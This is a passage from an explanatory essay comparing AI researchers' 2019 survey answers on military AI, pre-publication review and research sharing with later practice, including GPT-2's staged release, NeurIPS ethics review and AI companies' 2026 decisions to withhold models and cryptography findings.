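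OpenAI's deal suggests that one company's refusal may do little to change what the military can do when a competitor is ready to step in. But the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so replacing it was evidently not trivial. A refusal probably has the most effect when rival companies and their staff share the objection. The 2019 survey found that researchers were close to agreeing in their opposition to work on autonomous weapons, but far from it on logistics.

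A ban on full autonomy may also miss what ARI argues is the most urgent issue, the spread of modern AI into many kinds of military operations, most of which keep a human involved. The US military said humans made the final decisions when it used AI in the Iran conflict (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). A tool that suggests targets for an officer to approve would fall outside the 2019 definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the officer had very little time to check them.

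### What rivals' weapons might change

No survey of AI researchers on military work from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, so newer evidence on opinion comes from the general public. During the Anthropic dispute, Morning Consult polled 1,976 US adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that most respondents said technology companies should be allowed to limit how their AI is used. Majorities in both parties also wanted humans to stay in control of military AI.

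In a 2025 Gallup poll, Americans' opposition to AI weapons weakened when they were asked to suppose that rival countries were building them, much as support for military AI had risen in the 2018 Brookings poll. The 2019 survey asked machine learning researchers about work on autonomous weapons without mentioning what other countries were doing. Some of the 74% who opposed it might have answered differently if the question had described a Chinese or Russian programme.

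The CSET survey suggests that the firmest opponents of military AI work would be hard to persuade. Aiken and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to work on a Pentagon AI contract. Among those who already felt positive about such work, 40% chose a greater threat from foreign adversaries, compared with only 9% of those who felt negative (about three of 33 people).

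## Reviewing and sharing research: the 2019 answers and practice since

While the 2019 survey was running, machine learning researchers were also arguing about the harm their published work might do. The argument had begun on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would hold back the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, abuse and spam.

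The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version about 8% of that size, but did not release the training data or code. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions in steps and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a model with 345 million parameters that month and gave selected partners access to the two largest versions. By August it had released a version about half the full size to the public. Synced (2019) dates the release of the complete model to 5 November, so people answered the survey in the last weeks before it came out.

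Both sides could cite the experiment in their favor. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which could mean that the caution had worked or that the danger had been small. It also conceded that motivated people could build such models without any release. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI already knew in August of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. The delay therefore allowed some months for discussion, which is roughly what OpenAI had said it would do.

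Opinion outside the company was divided. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, though its author was not ready to say what OpenAI should have done. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended the decision and argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse released models.

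### An hour's discussion among the authors

The survey by Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review. It did not ask about GPT-2 directly. The team defined such review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever work has "some chance of adverse impacts". Under this definition, the lead and senior authors must take part, the discussion must last at least an hour, and it must be able to lead to real decisions, such as leaving parts of the research unpublished.

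This proposal is modest because the people who did the work discuss it among themselves, and no outside committee has to approve the result. A team could comply by talking for an hour and then deciding to publish everything.

| Institutions should practise pre-publication review | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 20% | 76 |
| Somewhat agree | 39% | 147 |
| Somewhat disagree | 19% | 72 |
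| Strongly disagree | 14% | 54 |
| Don't know | 6% | 24 |

The published total of 59% in favour comes from adding two rounded figures. The head count is 223 out of 373, or 59.8%.

In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that "a strong majority" of respondents wanted AI safety research to get higher priority and supported pre-publication review. In the 2022 short version, they kept "strong majority" for safety research but wrote only "a majority" for review. The later wording is better, since a third of respondents disagreed with pre-publication review.

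The 59% figure may also overstate support, because the question had no neutral option. When the survey offered one in a question on military logistics, 36% of respondents chose it. Some of the 39% who "somewhat" agreed with review would probably have done the same. But the question included an instruction to consider the burden of review, including researchers' time, so respondents were doing more than approving of ethics in the abstract.

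### What researchers thought people should share

The survey also asked how openly researchers should share seven aspects of their work. Each respondent rated three of the seven on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that researchers are encouraged to share, and a 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to.

| Aspect of research | Mean (0 to 5) | People asked | "Must be shared every time" |
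|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 172 | 84% |
| Results | 4.63 | 174 | 74% |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 161 | 66% |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 153 | Not reported |
| Code | 3.74 | 143 | 27% |
| Training data | 3.54 | 173 | 16% |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 143 | 22% |

The figure for training data in the appendix is 16%, which is lower than the 22% for trained models that Zhang and colleagues present as the low end of the range. Trained models still have the lowest mean because opinion on them was more spread out, with about 20% of respondents scoring them below 3, compared with 14% for training data.

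In addition to the 22%, another 31% said researchers need a very strong reason not to share a trained model, so just over half wanted at least a strong presumption in favour of sharing. Four in five thought researchers should at least be encouraged to share, so the 22% is not evidence of support for keeping models private.

Views on trained models varied by where people took their undergraduate degrees. Those with Asian degrees averaged 4.04 and those with North American degrees 3.16. The gap of 0.88 points has a margin of error of about 0.46 and remains significant after a strict correction for comparing three regions on seven aspects. People with Chinese degrees averaged only 3.67, so the result isn't specifically Chinese, and the survey data don't explain it.

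Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between academia and industry. The largest gap was again on trained models, where academics averaged 3.54 and industry researchers 3.05. Taken alone, that gap slightly exceeds its margin of error, but one such result among seven comparisons could easily be due to chance.

### Whether review and openness conflict

About 60% of respondents backed a review that can lead to withholding parts of a paper, and 84% of those asked about sharing methods said that authors must share a high-level description of them every time. If that group felt the same about review as everyone else, at least 44% of them (84 plus 60, minus 100) held both views, even though the two seem to conflict.

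The two views are compatible if a review leads authors to withhold something else. A team could describe its method in general terms and withhold the trained model, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The 2019 answers fit that pattern fairly well, because support for sharing ideas and results was nearly unanimous, while demand for code, data and models was much weaker.

Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the individuals who favoured review were less keen on sharing, but they ran a related test. People who knew more about AI safety research, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support review. The links were modest, with coefficients of 0.15 for familiarity and 0.25 for priority on an agreement scale that spans four points. Neither factor predicted how openly people thought research should be shared. Those coefficients were −0.04 and 0.02, and their margins of error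 make an effect larger than about 0.1 in either direction unlikely.

However, the sharing scale may have hidden some of the conflict. Its answers ranged from indifference to obligation, so a respondent who feared that a model might help criminals could at most say that sharing was optional, not that the model should stay private. The question was also about research in general, whereas the review question was limited to work that might do harm. Concern about safety could therefore have made people more willing to withhold *dangerous* work without affecting their sharing scores.

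### The case for review and its cost

The main argument for reviewing work before publication is that publication is hard to undo. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. The authors also know the work best and can often reduce a risk with little effort before it is public, for example by warning the owner of a vulnerable system. OpenAI pointed out in 2019 that people in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated how to publish work with obvious potential for misuse.

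An hour's discussion between two authors is little work compared with the months spent on a paper. A more serious weakness is that authors want their papers published, so they may not be the best judges of whether to publish. Bringing in outsiders reduces that conflict of interest but takes far more work, as NeurIPS, one of the two conferences the survey sampled from, soon found.

### Ethics review at NeurIPS

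In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. NeurIPS also warned in its call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, that it might reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality.

That year 22 ethics reviewers examined 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had raised ethical concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven with conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who quoted these figures in *The Ethics Board* (2021), thought the rejections could be legitimate but saw "a fine line" between legitimate reasons and disliking a paper's outcome or questions.

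Zhang and colleagues call this "a form of pre-publication review", which goes beyond their own definition. Respondents had endorsed a discussion among authors, but the NeurIPS process let outsiders influence whether the conference accepted a paper. The 59% is therefore not evidence that researchers wanted conferences to reject papers on ethical grounds.

The next year NeurIPS extended ethics review to any paper that a technical reviewer flagged, even if its science was weak. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reported that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who wrote at least 452 reviews and often had to read whole papers at short notice. The reviews led to one rejection on ethical grounds in the main track. Another eight papers were accepted on condition that their authors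 made changes, and some authors said the feedback had improved their work.

An experiment that year also showed that the flagging was inconsistent. Two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flagging wasn't random, but whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who read it. The ethics experts also disagreed in about a quarter of the cases with two ethics reviews, where one expert saw an ethical issue and the other saw none.

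Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that technical reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers in 2022, at least 103 of which turned out to have no apparent ethical problem. They preferred educating authors to penalising them. They also report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up their own ethics reviews, citing NeurIPS as an impetus. These internal reviews are closer to what the survey asked about, since its question concerned institutions.

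The current written rules are less demanding than those of 2020. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist that covers societal impact but no longer requires a separate statement. Its code of ethics calls for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse and calls on authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The conference also refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, a rule that most of the 2019 respondents would probably have welcomed. Ethics reviewers only advise, but the programme chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes such rejections as rare and says it has in past cases invited authors to revise and resubmit.

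Rejecting a paper may not keep dangerous work from the public. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before and during review, so anyone may already be able to download a paper that the ethics reviewers are still discussing. Only an earlier review, inside the team or the institution, can reliably keep such work from being released.

### Companies that withhold models and findings

Companies now make the most consequential decisions about publication. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of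 the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, which went to trusted partners first and the public later. But OpenAI eventually published the complete GPT-2 for anyone to download, while Anthropic's general release let customers use its model on the company's terms without letting them download it. On the survey's scale, this does not count as sharing the trained model.

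Anthropic has also had to decide what to do with discoveries its models help make. In July 2026, it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Neither attack affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher.

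On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI took the opposite course. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

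The difference between July and December is easy to defend, since the later findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027. Publishing an attack before others have moved could expose them. But the companies also warned that others besides American labs are doing such research, and two labs made discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could too. As with GPT-2, secrecy probably gives everyone else time to prepare, and its value depends on how quickly they use that time.

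### What secrecy costs

Taken literally, most of the 2019 answers would not support withholding as much as the companies did in December. They withheld even a high-level description of their methods, which 84% of respondents had said authors must share every time. Few of those respondents were likely thinking of a flaw in the internet's cryptography, and some would surely have made an exception for one. The usual compromise is to publish the idea and withhold the tools, but that does not work when the idea itself is dangerous.

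Secrecy makes it harder for other researchers to check a result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, says the July attack on HAWK was easy to verify because researchers could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovered keys. Outsiders cannot do that with the December findings. Confidential checking is possible. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid after a US briefing, but the public has to trust the agency's judgment.

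Rumours also spread in the absence of detail. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to*, described a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Official messages did little to help, as one US notice on 2 December called the discoveries a significant threat, while a statement by three federal bodies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat.

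A longer-term objection is that very few people end up with the knowledge. The Rupture Brief, an unsigned newsletter, complained in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. The newsletter is a weak source for facts, but the argument does not depend on its reliability. It would have had some appeal to the 2019 respondents, who trusted scientific associations and international research bodies most to shape AI in the public interest and had less trust in Western technology companies and the US government.

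### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Companies also have reasons to withhold work that are unrelated to preventing harm. For example, a firm that sells access to a model would lose money by giving the model away. The survey didn't ask respondents to distinguish between these motives, so the low scores for sharing trained models could reflect fear of misuse, respect for trade secrets or the trouble of preparing files to share.

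Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two motives apart. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In March 2019, a month after it withheld GPT-2, it announced that it would change from a non-profit into a "capped-profit" company. The timing looked suspicious, but OpenAI's later conduct fits the safety explanation better. It named the harms it feared, let outside researchers study the model, and released the complete model once it saw no strong evidence of misuse, though it did not release the full training data.

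Those are reasonable criteria for other cases. The December findings meet some of them, because the companies named the danger and told the government, and neither has an obvious commercial reason to hide a flaw in other people's cryptography. They have not said when, or whether, they will publish the methods. Keeping a model's weights private after its general release is a more mixed case, since there are both safety and commercial reasons to do it.

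NeurIPS also makes some allowance for commercial limits. It asks for enough information to reproduce a paper's results, but accepts that authors may be unable to submit self-contained code when their work depends on proprietary software, as long as the proprietary part isn't the contribution they claim.

No later survey seems to have repeated the 2019 questions on review and sharing, so it is unclear whether researchers' views have changed along with company practice. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe the largest recent survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Their summary focuses on the technology's risks and benefits and includes no views on pre-publication review. They found that researchers and the public largely agreed on which risks deserve priority, and that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what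 worried them most.
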